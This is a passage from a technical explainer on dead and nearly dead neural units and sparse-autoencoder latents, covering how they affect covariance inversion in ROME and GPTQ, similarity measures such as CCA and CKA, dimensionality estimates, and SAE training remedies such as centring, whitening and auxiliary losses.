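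For exactly dead units, using the pseudo-inverse is equivalent to dropping the units, provided the live units' covariance matrix is invertible. Both methods ignore a unit that fires for the first time, as does the method in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (2021), which avoids a singular matrix by first projecting activations onto a smaller number of principal components. Anomaly detection then loses useful information, because the firing of a unit that was silent on the whole reference sample is good evidence that the input is unusual. Counting such firings separately would keep that evidence without letting it dominate the distance.

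Some software handles dead units explicitly. GPTQ, a method for storing weights at lower precision, inverts a matrix built from a layer's inputs. The code in vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.quantization.gptq.gptq_quantize* replaces any zeros on the matrix's diagonal with 1 and sets the corresponding weights to zero. It then adds 1% of the average diagonal entry to the whole diagonal. The first step affects only inputs that were exactly zero, while the second limits the influence of nearly dead ones. If the inversion still fails, the code issues a warning and uses simple rounding. Zeroing the weights changes nothing on the calibration data, but if an input that was always zero there later becomes active, it will have no effect.

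### Editing a fact with ROME

ROME edits a fact in a language model by changing one matrix of weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where one example makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The method treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory. Its input is a key k, the vector of hidden-unit activations at the last token of the subject's name, and its output is a value v. To make the key k\* produce a new value v\*, ROME uses

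W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the change needed in the output. C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, without subtracting the mean. A dead unit therefore still produces a row and column of zeros. One unit stuck at −0.05 usually doesn't make this version of the matrix singular, but two such units do, because their columns are identical.

The inverse is meant to protect other facts by steering the edit away from directions that many existing keys use and towards those that few use (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, 2026). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that, for normally distributed activations, ROME makes the edit that adds the least variance to the layer's output. The proof assumes that every eigenvalue of C is above zero. Changing a dead unit's outgoing weights adds no variance,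 so when a unit is dead there is no longer a single best edit.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) assumes that a large enough sample of keys guarantees invertibility. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units per MLP layer, so 6,400 independent keys are enough, and in practice editors use far more. But if even one unit is dead, the keys span at most 6,399 dimensions, so no sample can contain 6,400 independent keys. The assumption is reasonable for GPT-2 XL, whose GELU units almost never output an exact zero. It would fail in the OPT layers where Voita and colleagues found dead ReLU units.

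Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, reduced the sample from 44 million tokens to a small multiple of the number of units. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest samples sometimes gave a singular matrix, which has no inverse, and they fixed this by adding a small regularisation term. They attribute the failure to correlated activations. This is a more likely cause than dead units, since Singh and Sajjad found almost none in the blocks of Llama-2-7B they tested.

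A nearly dead unit can account for almost all of an edit. Suppose the units are uncorrelated and k\* contains 100 ordinary units, each with an output of 1 and an average squared output of 1, plus one rare unit with an output of 0.5 and an average squared output of one millionth. Each unit's share of the edit is proportional to its squared output divided by its average squared output. The ordinary units contribute 100 in total and the rare unit contributes 250,000, so 99.96% of the change passes through the rare unit. If a rephrased question does not activate that unit, the edit almost disappears. Adding ε = 0.01 to each average squared output reduces the rare unit's share to about 20%.

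Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence for this kind of fragility in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. They edited several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then rephrased the prompts. The keys hardly changed, with cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 between phrasings, but the edit's output moved by an average distance of 26.1, more than the shift of about 23.3 that the edited answers could tolerate. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike, reduced the shift to 17.4.

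They think the inverse causes this by amplifying low-variance directions. That is plausible, but using the identity matrix also changes how strongly the method enforces the edit, and a weaker edit would also move less. Dead units probably don't cause the low-variance directions in this model, for the same reason as in Llama-2-7B.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of units in each so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finding further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One common summary, given in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), is the sum of the squared correlations divided by p, the number of units in the narrower layer. Calculating the correlations involves whitening both layers, which fails if either layer has a dead unit.

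After a repair, the score still depends on whether p counts only the live units or the full width of the layer. If a layer with 4,096 units, of which 1,000 are live, is compared with itself, the result is 1,000 correlations, all equal to 1. Dividing their sum by the number of live units gives a score of 1, while dividing by the full width gives 0.24, even though the two layers are identical.

Nearly dead units can raise the similarity score instead. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. Suppose we have 2,000 examples and a layer of 4,096 units. If 3,096 of the units are exactly dead, the layer has 1,000 dimensions and CCA can still be informative, although two unrelated layers like this would have an average squared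 correlation of about 0.5. If those 3,096 units vary slightly and independently, the layer fills all the dimensions that 2,000 examples allow. Every canonical correlation with another such layer is then 1, even if the two are unrelated.

*Introduction*, the tutorial for Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), recommends using five to ten times as many examples as units. It also uses a small constant to remove units with very small activations and regularise the calculation. The table gives the tutorial's results for the second hidden layer of two networks trained on MNIST, each 500 units wide, and for random data of the same shape.

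| Summary | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| CCA on the top 20 principal components (SVCCA) | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Mean of the top 20 correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |

Similarity scores for the same two layers range from 0.41 to 0.96, depending on the measure. The plain mean is lowest because it weights every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. SVCCA discards low-variance directions before comparing the layers, so it also removes dead and nearly dead units as long as they carry little of the variance. The tutorial warns that this may be a mistake for saturating activation functions. A tanh unit that varies only slightly near 1 has low variance, but the variation may be meaningful.

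### What zeros leave unchanged

Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance. Adding a dead unit appends a zero to each existing eigenvector and adds one eigenvalue of zero. The existing components are otherwise unchanged, as are their variances and the share of total variance each explains.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between layers, doesn't change either. Let X and Y hold the mean-centred activations of two layers, with one row per example and one column per unit. Kornblith and colleagues define it as

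CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Adding all-zero columns to X adds all-zero columns to YᵀX, and all-zero rows and columns to XᵀX. Neither sum of squares changes, and YᵀY doesn't involve X, so CKA is the same.

The same is true of any measure that uses only distances or dot products between examples, including nearest-neighbour measures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that small samples can inflate the usual estimate of CKA. Dead units don't add to this inflation, because the estimate also depends only on dot products between examples.

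Dead units do change the result when researchers compare two examples by correlating their activation vectors across units, because correlation subtracts each vector's own average. For example, the correlation between (1, 2) and (2, 1) is −1. Adding two dead units gives (1, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0), and the correlation rises to 0.64 because both examples have zero activation on the added units. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract an average, so it stays at 0.8.

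### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations use. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² ÷ Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) is k. Dead units add only zero eigenvalues, which contribute nothing to either sum in the PR formula, so they leave PR unchanged.

Consider a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated units, of which 1,000 have a variance of 1 and 3,096 have a variance of one millionth. The eigenvalues are simply the variances:

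PR = (1,000 + 0.003)² ÷ (1,000 + 0.000000003) ≈ 1,000

PR equals the number of live units, 1,000, so these units are as spread out as they could be. PR is also 24% of the layer's width, which could wrongly suggest that the network compresses its information into a small subspace. Dividing PR by the number of live units therefore gives a better description than dividing it by the width.

Standardising gives every unit a variance of 1, so PR becomes 4,096² ÷ 4,096 = 4,096. The layer now seems to use its full width, although three quarters of those dimensions carried about three millionths of the original variance. If the 3,096 units had been exactly dead, scikit-learn's StandardScaler would have left them at zero and PR would still be 1,000.

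Standardising also makes CKA sensitive to nearly dead units. Suppose two layers share 1,000 live units, and each has 3,096 nearly dead units that vary independently. With enough data, raw CKA is almost exactly 1. After standardising, it falls to 1,000 ÷ 4,096, or 0.24.

A small sample can hide the problem. For d uncorrelated units with equal variances and N examples, the measured PR is about dN ÷ (d + N). With 100,000 examples, standardising the layer described above raises PR from about 990 to 3,935. With 240 examples, PR rises only from 194 to 227. The closer agreement between the raw and standardised figures in the smaller sample reflects the lack of data, but it could be mistaken for evidence that inactive units have little effect.

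### When a few dimensions dominate

The residual stream often has the opposite imbalance, with a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations, which are exceptionally large values in a small number of coordinates, to one MLP block in each model. That block produces them when a particular coordinate of its input is extreme enough.

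Activation sizes differ greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In models with very large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the effect on the participation ratio in three models.

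| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Raw PR | PR after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

The raw figures for Qwen and Llama are little guide to how many dimensions these models use for anything else. They also suggest that the imbalance involves more than one coordinate. If a coordinate with 59% of the variance were uncorrelated with the others, PR would be between 1.9 and 2.9. A PR of 1.0 requires a single direction with at least about 95% of the variance. If both figures describe the same activations, several large coordinates must vary together. Standardising each coordinate separately doesn't remove that correlation.

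Reblitz-Richardson also calculates the standard deviations without "sink" tokens, which receive a lot of attention and often have massive activations. If the raw figures included those tokens, leaving them out may explain some of the increase.

Dominant dimensions can also ruin a null, the baseline for what a measurement would give by chance. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether two directions were unusually similar by comparing their cosine with cosines between random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations. This is normally a stricter test than sampling all directions evenly, but if one direction holds nearly all the variance, almost every random draw points along it.

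The 95th percentile of these random cosines, ignoring sign, was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.26 in OLMo. In Qwen, two directions with a cosine of 0.95 would not stand out from chance. A similar test, which measured how much of a direction lies within a chosen subspace, had a 95th percentile of 0.92 in Qwen. Chance alone could give a result close to the maximum, so the test could not distinguish a real relationship from a random one.

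Standardising did not settle every case. Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing each coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance, and the two methods disagreed on one direction linked to refusing requests. It scored 0.20 after standardising, above the controls at 0.10, but 0.21 after removing the dominant coordinates, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no correction of the null can be trusted when the methods disagree like this, so the direction should be measured at another token position or with another prompt format.

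### Information outside the main components

Components with low variance can still carry information. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages, across 21 language models. One measure keeps the principal components that explain 98% of the variance, then checks whether tokens from different languages fall into the same clusters. In every model that scored highly, two components explained 98% of the variance at the highest-scoring layer, although some of these models have 5,120 dimensions.

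To find out what the measure was missing, they trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a token came from. At the high-scoring layers, probes restricted to the main components did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded directions were 96% to 99% accurate. The languages had seemed to mix only because the method discarded the directions that separate them.

The measure can also miss real sharing. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model that needs 1,702 components to reach 98%, scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. Yet after training on tasks in English, XGLM averaged 55% on the same tasks in other languages, compared with 41% for OPT.

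Linear CKA did poorly for a different reason. Its averages for all 21 models fell between 0.58 and 0.73, and their rank correlation with performance across languages was 0.14. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to a large component shared by all the activation vectors. If the calculation subtracts the mean, as Kornblith and colleagues' definition requires, a constant component can't be the cause. Variation along a few dominant directions could be, because raw linear CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out. Dead units don't affect CKA, but that doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing.

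Mean-centring and standardising solve different problems, as OPT-6.7B illustrates. Pairs of randomly chosen activation vectors from this model have an average cosine of 0.99, which implies a very large offset. Mean-centring would remove that offset. There would be little reason to standardise as well, because 3,477 components are needed to explain 98% of the variance, so no small group of directions dominates.

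### Whether to standardise

Standardising improves a measurement when a few dimensions dominate but damages it when many units are nearly dead. A layer can have both problems, and a compromise is to divide each mean-centred unit by √(σ² + ε) instead of by σ. Variances well above ε, whether ordinary or very large, become about 1, while those well below it stay close to 0. The table shows the effect on three made-up layers of 4,096 uncorrelated units, in which ordinary units have a variance of 1, nearly dead units one millionth, and the dominant unit one million.

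| Layer | Raw PR | PR after standardising | PR with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary units, 3,096 nearly dead | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,001 |
| 4,095 ordinary units, 1 dominant | 1.0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 999 ordinary units, 1 dominant, 3,096 nearly dead | 1.0 | 4,096 | 1,001 |

In the last layer, the raw figure is about a thousand times too small and the standardised one is four times too large.

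A workable rule is to remove the exactly dead units first, record how many there were, and use the live count wherever a formula divides by the layer's width. The remaining units can then be sorted by variance. Standardising makes little difference if the variances are all similar, but is worthwhile if only the top few stand out. If there is also a group of units with variances far below the rest, they can be dropped, or ε can be set between their variances and those of ordinary units.

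The choice of ε should not depend on the dominant units. In Holmström and colleagues' models, a cut-off set as a fraction of total variance discarded the directions that identified the language, which had low variance only compared with the top two components. The mean and median variance are also unreliable for choosing ε. In the first layer of the table, the median is one millionth because most units are nearly dead, and in the third, the mean is about 244 because of a single unit. A plot of the sorted variances on a logarithmic scale would show the gap in both layers. Where there is no gap, any single ε is arbitrary, so it is better to report the result for several values.

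## Why do sparse autoencoders have dead latents, and how do these change the results?

An SAE latent is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every example, or if it is never among the largest latents that the SAE keeps. Many latents are dead before training starts because the model activations fed to the SAE lie far from zero or vary mostly in a few directions. Dead latents make the dictionary smaller than its stated size, and a score averaged over only the surviving latents doesn't reflect this reduction.

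### Negative sums and lost rankings

For an activation vector x, latent i has the input sum

aᵢ = wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ

where wᵢ holds the latent's encoder weights, cᵢ is its own bias and b is the bias that all the latents share. The decoder weights set the direction that each active latent adds to the reconstruction. A ReLU SAE sets negative sums to zero and uses a penalty to keep most latents inactive. A TopK SAE also sets negative sums to zero, but then keeps only the k largest values for each input. A latent in a TopK SAE can therefore have a positive sum on many inputs and still be dead, because it never ranks among the top k.

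Simon and colleagues derived the share of latents that never reach the top k at the start of training. Their argument extends the one for single units. When the offset γ is large, a latent's sum depends mostly on how well its weights line up with the mean activation, so nearly the same k latents win on every input. To join them, a latent has to reach a level about t_k standard deviations above the average latent, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) and n is the number of latents in the dictionary. The largest upward swing it can expect in N examples is C/γ on the same scale. This gives

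P(dead) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

Setting t_k to 0 gives the formula for ReLU units. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15 and N = 100,000, the formula gives a dead fraction of Φ(2.42 − 0.28), or about 98%, so only about 130 of the 8,192 latents would ever fire.

| Offset γ | Sum negative on every example | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
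| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the latents in the middle column. The formula assumes that the same latents win on every input, so it is unreliable at small offsets. In tests on artificial activations, it became accurate above an offset of about 3.

Simon and colleagues compared the offset with the share of latents dead at the start in 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k, compared with 0.82 for latents whose sums were always negative. Two layers, one from the protein model ESM3 and one from the molecular structure model AlphaFold3, had offsets of about 15. Both started with about 98% dead latents, as the formula predicts.

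These correlations depend on rescaling each activation vector to a standard length before measuring the offset. Without rescaling, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so layers with larger offsets appeared to have fewer dead latents. The rescaling is justified because, while the biases are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number changes neither the sign nor the ranking of the sums. Raw offsets can be badly misleading for models whose activation vectors vary a lot in length.

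### Why training revives some latents and not others

Like a silent ReLU unit, a dead latent can recover only if something else changes. Simon and colleagues found that outranked latents recover when the outputs of the latents ranked above them shrink, while latents with negative sums recover when the shared bias b moves towards the mean, which removes the constant part of the sum.

They separated the outranked latents from those with negative sums by holding b fixed in some runs on artificial activations with an offset of 20. The outranked latents recovered within about 200,000 steps whether or not b could change. The latents with negative sums never recovered when b was fixed. When b could change, they recovered slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. At offsets of 30 or more, between 75% and 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

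The bias b moves slowly toward the mean because the gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, while the gradient for the bias is not. When the inputs are large, the live latents can learn to reproduce the mean with tiny changes to their weights, which leaves little reconstruction error to push the bias. When only b was trained, it covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87% after a million steps.

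Whether dead latents recover depends on the length of the mean as well as on the offset. The mean activation in AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000, compared with about 500 in the ESM3 layer with the same offset. After equal training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. A rough calculation shows that the bias moves too slowly to reach such a distant mean. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, 100,000 steps of an optimiser like Adam could move one coordinate by at most about 100, which is about 0.1% of the distance if most of AlphaFold3's mean lay in one coordinate. The bias had in fact covered less than 0.3%.

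The total number of dead latents can also hide large changes in which latents are dead and why. As the winning latents shrink, outranked latents take some of their places, but some of the shrinking latents fall below zero and die. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points while the share with negative sums rose by 76. The total barely changed, but most of the remaining dead latents now had negative sums, and these are harder to revive.

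### Centring the activations

Starting b at the centre of the activations removes the constant part of every sum, so the offset no longer causes any latent to start out dead. Simon and colleagues tested this on a middle layer of ESM3, where the offset was about 8. Around 75% of latents were dead at the end of normal training, compared with almost none when centring was used.

They also tested whether the extra latents were useful, using 187 biological concepts from a protein database. They counted a concept as captured if a classifier using a single latent could detect it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Each SAE allowed 16 active latents per input.

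| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192. The uncentred SAE may well have had fewer live latents, since only about 1,400 of 8,192 were live in a similar uncentred ESM3 run that allowed 64 active latents. We can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from having more live latents and how much from having better ones. The improvement was clearer on artificial data with known features, where the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

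Having fewer dead latents does not guarantee a better dictionary. Applying layer normalisation to the ESM3 activations cut their share to about 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer concepts than one trained on the original activations.

The choice of which centre to subtract from the activations can also matter. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with very large activations pull the average away from most of the data. In one layer of DINOv3-B, subtracting the average raised the share of latents that were dead at the start from 58% to 92%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, reduced it to zero. In the other 15 models, the two centres were close enough that the choice made no practical difference.

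For SAEs without a fixed k, the dead share also has to be read alongside the number of active latents, because these SAEs can avoid dead latents by giving up sparsity. This happened on AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1 with centred JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent. They had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents were active per input when the target was 64.

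### When the variation lies in a few directions

In Evo1, centring reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, but about 58% were still dead after training. Many latents stay dead because just 4 of the layer's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. Latents that line up with those components have sums that vary widely, so they rank highest on every input. The other latents' sums barely vary, so those latents never rank high enough to activate.

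Simon and colleagues measured this concentration with the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component i,

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals m when m components have equal variance and the others have none. Simon and colleagues suggest that centring alone will leave many dead latents if the effective rank is below about 2% of the layer's width. To check this, they took each model's layer with the most dead latents after centring. The table lists the eight layers below 2%, with the share of latents outranked at the start of training.

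| Model | Effective rank, % of width | Outranked without centring | Outranked after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base | 1.44 | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large | 1.85 | 51.0% | 0.5% |

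In the other eleven models, at most 1% of latents were outranked after centring. An effective rank above 2% is therefore good evidence that centring is enough. Below 2% the rule is less reliable, since three of the eight layers had almost no dead latents left. When the effective rank is low, it is better to count dead latents after centring before deciding whether to whiten.

Whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, removed all the remaining deaths at the start in every model. Standardising each coordinate still left 49% of latents dead in Evo1, because it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates. Partial whitening was enough in Evo1. When Simon and colleagues raised each component's variance to the power 1 − α, the deaths had disappeared by an α of about 0.6. At that setting, a component that originally had 1,000 times the variance of another has about 16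 times as much.

Whitening changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. An error in a direction that hardly varied before whitening now counts as much as an error in the main directions. This may help if the minor directions hold useful information, as they did for language identity in Holmström and colleagues' models, but it hurts if they are mostly noise.

### Attention outputs

SAEs trained on the outputs of attention blocks also have many dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Across a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the layers with lower effective ranks had more dead latents.

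These percentages can't be compared with the 2% rule because Wang and colleagues calculate the shares pᵢ from standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. For two components with variances of 100 and 1, the effective rank is 1.36 using standard deviations and 1.06 using variances.

Effective rank also explains only part of why latents die. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank at layer 15 of Llama (3,611) as at layer 23 (3,634). But in sparse autoencoders with 65,536 latents and 32 active per token, 61% of the latents were dead at layer 15 and only 1.4% at layer 23.

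Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, projects the latents' starting weights onto the top principal components, usually 768 of 4,096. The table shows its effect on SAEs trained on attention outputs from layers 7 and 15, with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token. AuxK is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed.

| Layer | Method | Dead latents | Normalised reconstruction error |
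|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Standard | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| 15 | AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | New initialisation | 4 | 0.317 |
| 7 | Standard | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | New initialisation | 5,308 | 0.289 |

At layer 15, AuxK nearly doubled the number of live latents but reduced reconstruction error by only about 3%. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor way to detect that half a dictionary is dead. At layer 7, the new initialisation left over 5,000 more dead latents than AuxK but had lower error. Many of the latents that AuxK revives seem to contribute little to reconstruction.

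Since only the starting weights changed, the experiment shows that they cause many of the deaths. It doesn't show that low rank is the reason, and Wang and colleagues leave that question open. Another possible reason is the offset from the activations' mean, which nothing removed because their SAEs started with both biases at zero. If the mean had no particular tendency to lie along the top 768 components, projecting the weights onto them would keep most of the variation but only about √(768/4,096), or 43%, of the mean's length. The offset in the latents' inputs would therefore fall by more than half. Running the standard SAE on centred attention outputs would help to separate the two explanations.

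### Features that overlap

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute dead latents to correlated features, a problem they call feature starvation. When two dictionary directions are nearly parallel, either one can explain the same input, and a small change in the input can switch the best choice from one to the other. An SAE encoder is a single layer and can't learn such abrupt switches well, so it uses some of the directions and leaves the rest unused.

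An experiment on artificial data with 1,024 true features tested whether overlap between features causes dead latents. TopK SAEs had few dead latents when the features were independent, but about 97% of their latents were dead when the features shared a strong common component. This is good evidence that overlap can cause dead latents. However, the common component might also have shifted the mean of the data, and the encoder, as written in the paper, does not subtract a mean first, so this shift could account for some of the effect.

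Their alternative replaces the hard top-k rule with an L1 penalty that is weaker for latents that are often active, and a penalty on squared activations that makes the best solution more stable. The table shows the results for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 131,072 latents.

| Approximate active latents per token | Dead, TopK | Dead, alternative | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, alternative |
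|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

At 32 active latents, the alternative had almost four times as many live latents as TopK but explained less than half as much variance. Whether the extra latents justify that loss depends on what they represent, and Chaudhry and colleagues did not have people or language models assess the latents' interpretability. They also trained every SAE without resampling or auxiliary losses, so the 80% to 88% of latents that were dead is a higher share than a researcher using TopK with these methods should expect.

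### Resampling and auxiliary losses

Resampling gives dead latents new weights, usually pointing towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. If a latent has other learned parameters, those may need to be reset too. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE for the language model SmolLM3-3B in which each latent also has learned thresholds. Training became unstable in every run that resampled a latent's weights but kept its old thresholds, and stayed stable in every run that reset both.

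Auxiliary losses greatly reduce the number of dead latents on some activations. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings for medical search. With 9,216 latents and 64 active, 29.4% were dead on embeddings from Google's Gemini, and an auxiliary loss cut this to 0.4%. Without the auxiliary loss, the dead share fell to 14.1% with 128 active latents and 4.1% with 256. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with fewer active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, and some never revived them all.

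AuxK has a more basic limit when the offset is large, because it gives no gradient to a latent whose sum is always negative. It sets negative sums to zero before using the dead latents for reconstruction. Simon and colleagues found that it doesn't make the bias learn faster either. It does give outranked latents a training signal before their sums fall below zero, which prevents many new deaths at offsets of 10 to 20. At 30 or more, most of the latents with negative sums started that way, so there are fewer new deaths to prevent. In the ESM3 layer with an offset of about 8, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 75% to 25% and then stopped helping.

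The remedy therefore depends on the cause. Centring corrects a large offset, while whitening or a better initialisation addresses low rank. AuxK mostly helps latents whose sums are positive but too small to be selected. A researcher can tell which problem an SAE has by counting how many latents have sums that are never positive, and how many have sums that are sometimes positive but never large enough to be selected.

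### Latents that fire too rarely to count

Some latents that count as dead do fire, but only rarely. In *SynthSAEBench*, these appeared mostly in SAEs that allowed about 15 active latents per input, despite an auxiliary loss. The paper attributes this to the SAEs settling on poor solutions, so the latents may not have found rare but genuine features.

The counting window also determines which latents a repair method changes. Suppose a latent has learned a real feature that appears once in a million examples. With the window of 256,000 examples that Simon and colleagues used in training, the chance that it hasn't fired in the last window is e^(−0.256), or 77%, so the repair method would usually treat it as dead. An auxiliary loss may do it little harm, but resampling would erase it. Frequent resampling with a short window can therefore lower the number of dead latents by removing the rarest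 features from the dictionary.

### The usable size of a dictionary

If a share f of n latents is dead, the usable dictionary has at most n(1 − f) latents. SAEs are supposed to be overcomplete, meaning that they have more directions than the activations have dimensions, because otherwise they can't separate more features than dimensions. With enough dead latents, the usable dictionary may no longer be overcomplete. The table converts the death rates that Wang and colleagues report for layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, into numbers of live latents.

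| Activations | Active per token | Live of 16,384 | Live of 32,768 | Live of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 32 | 2,490 | 3,175 | 3,919 |
| Attention output | 128 | 8,217 | 14,103 | 23,049 |
| Residual stream | 32 | 16,120 | 30,576 | 54,329 |

With 32 active latents, even the dictionary with 65,536 latents, nominally 16 times overcomplete, had only about 0.96 live latents per dimension of the attention output. It could still be overcomplete for the directions that matter most, because the effective rank of these outputs is only 2,351.

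Nominal size is especially misleading in scaling experiments. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents quadruples the nominal size of the first dictionary in the table but increases the number of live latents by only 57%. If the results hardly improve, we can't conclude that the activations contain few further features, because most of the added latents were dead. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting reconstruction error against the number of live latents.

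The number of live latents can overstate how many different features an SAE has learned. In Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Llama, the most similar pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 1.000, so at least two latents were duplicates. A count of distinct directions would show how common duplicates were, which the maximum similarity does not.

An SAE with no dead latents can still be poor. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that used matching pursuit, a method that chooses latents one at a time, never had dead latents and reconstructed the data best. But they recovered the true features poorly, because they used overlaps between features to reduce the reconstruction error.

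### Scores that cover only the survivors

Automated interpretability scores usually leave out dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a procedure that is still typical. It collects text on which a latent activates and asks a language model to describe what the examples have in common. The model then uses this description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A dead latent can't be scored this way because it has no activating text to describe, and because its activations are always zero, which makes the correlation undefined.

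Excluding dead latents is reasonable if the score is meant to describe only the live ones, but the number excluded has to be reported with the score, and sometimes it isn't. EleutherAI's open-source scoring pipeline, Delphi, reportedly dropped dead latents silently, and a later change was meant to log this more clearly. That account is informal, but any pipeline that starts from activating examples has to exclude dead latents at some point, because they have none.

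A score based only on live latents can miss a large difference between SAEs. Wang and colleagues rated 50 latents from a standard SAE and 50 from one with their new initialisation, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Of these, 30 from the standard SAE and 31 from the other scored at least 4 out of 5. If the SAEs had as many live latents as in the main layer 15 experiment, those shares would mean about 10,000 well-rated latents in the standard SAE and 20,000 in the other.

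The average can even fall while the number of interpretable latents rises. Suppose an SAE has 2,000 live latents, of which 70% are interpretable, and a repair method raises the number of live latents to 8,000, of which 50% are interpretable. The SAE now has 4,000 interpretable latents instead of 1,400. Scoring dead latents as zero would avoid this problem, but the average would then mix the quality of the live latents with their number. Simon and colleagues instead plot the scores of all 8,192 latents from highest to lowest, which shows both.

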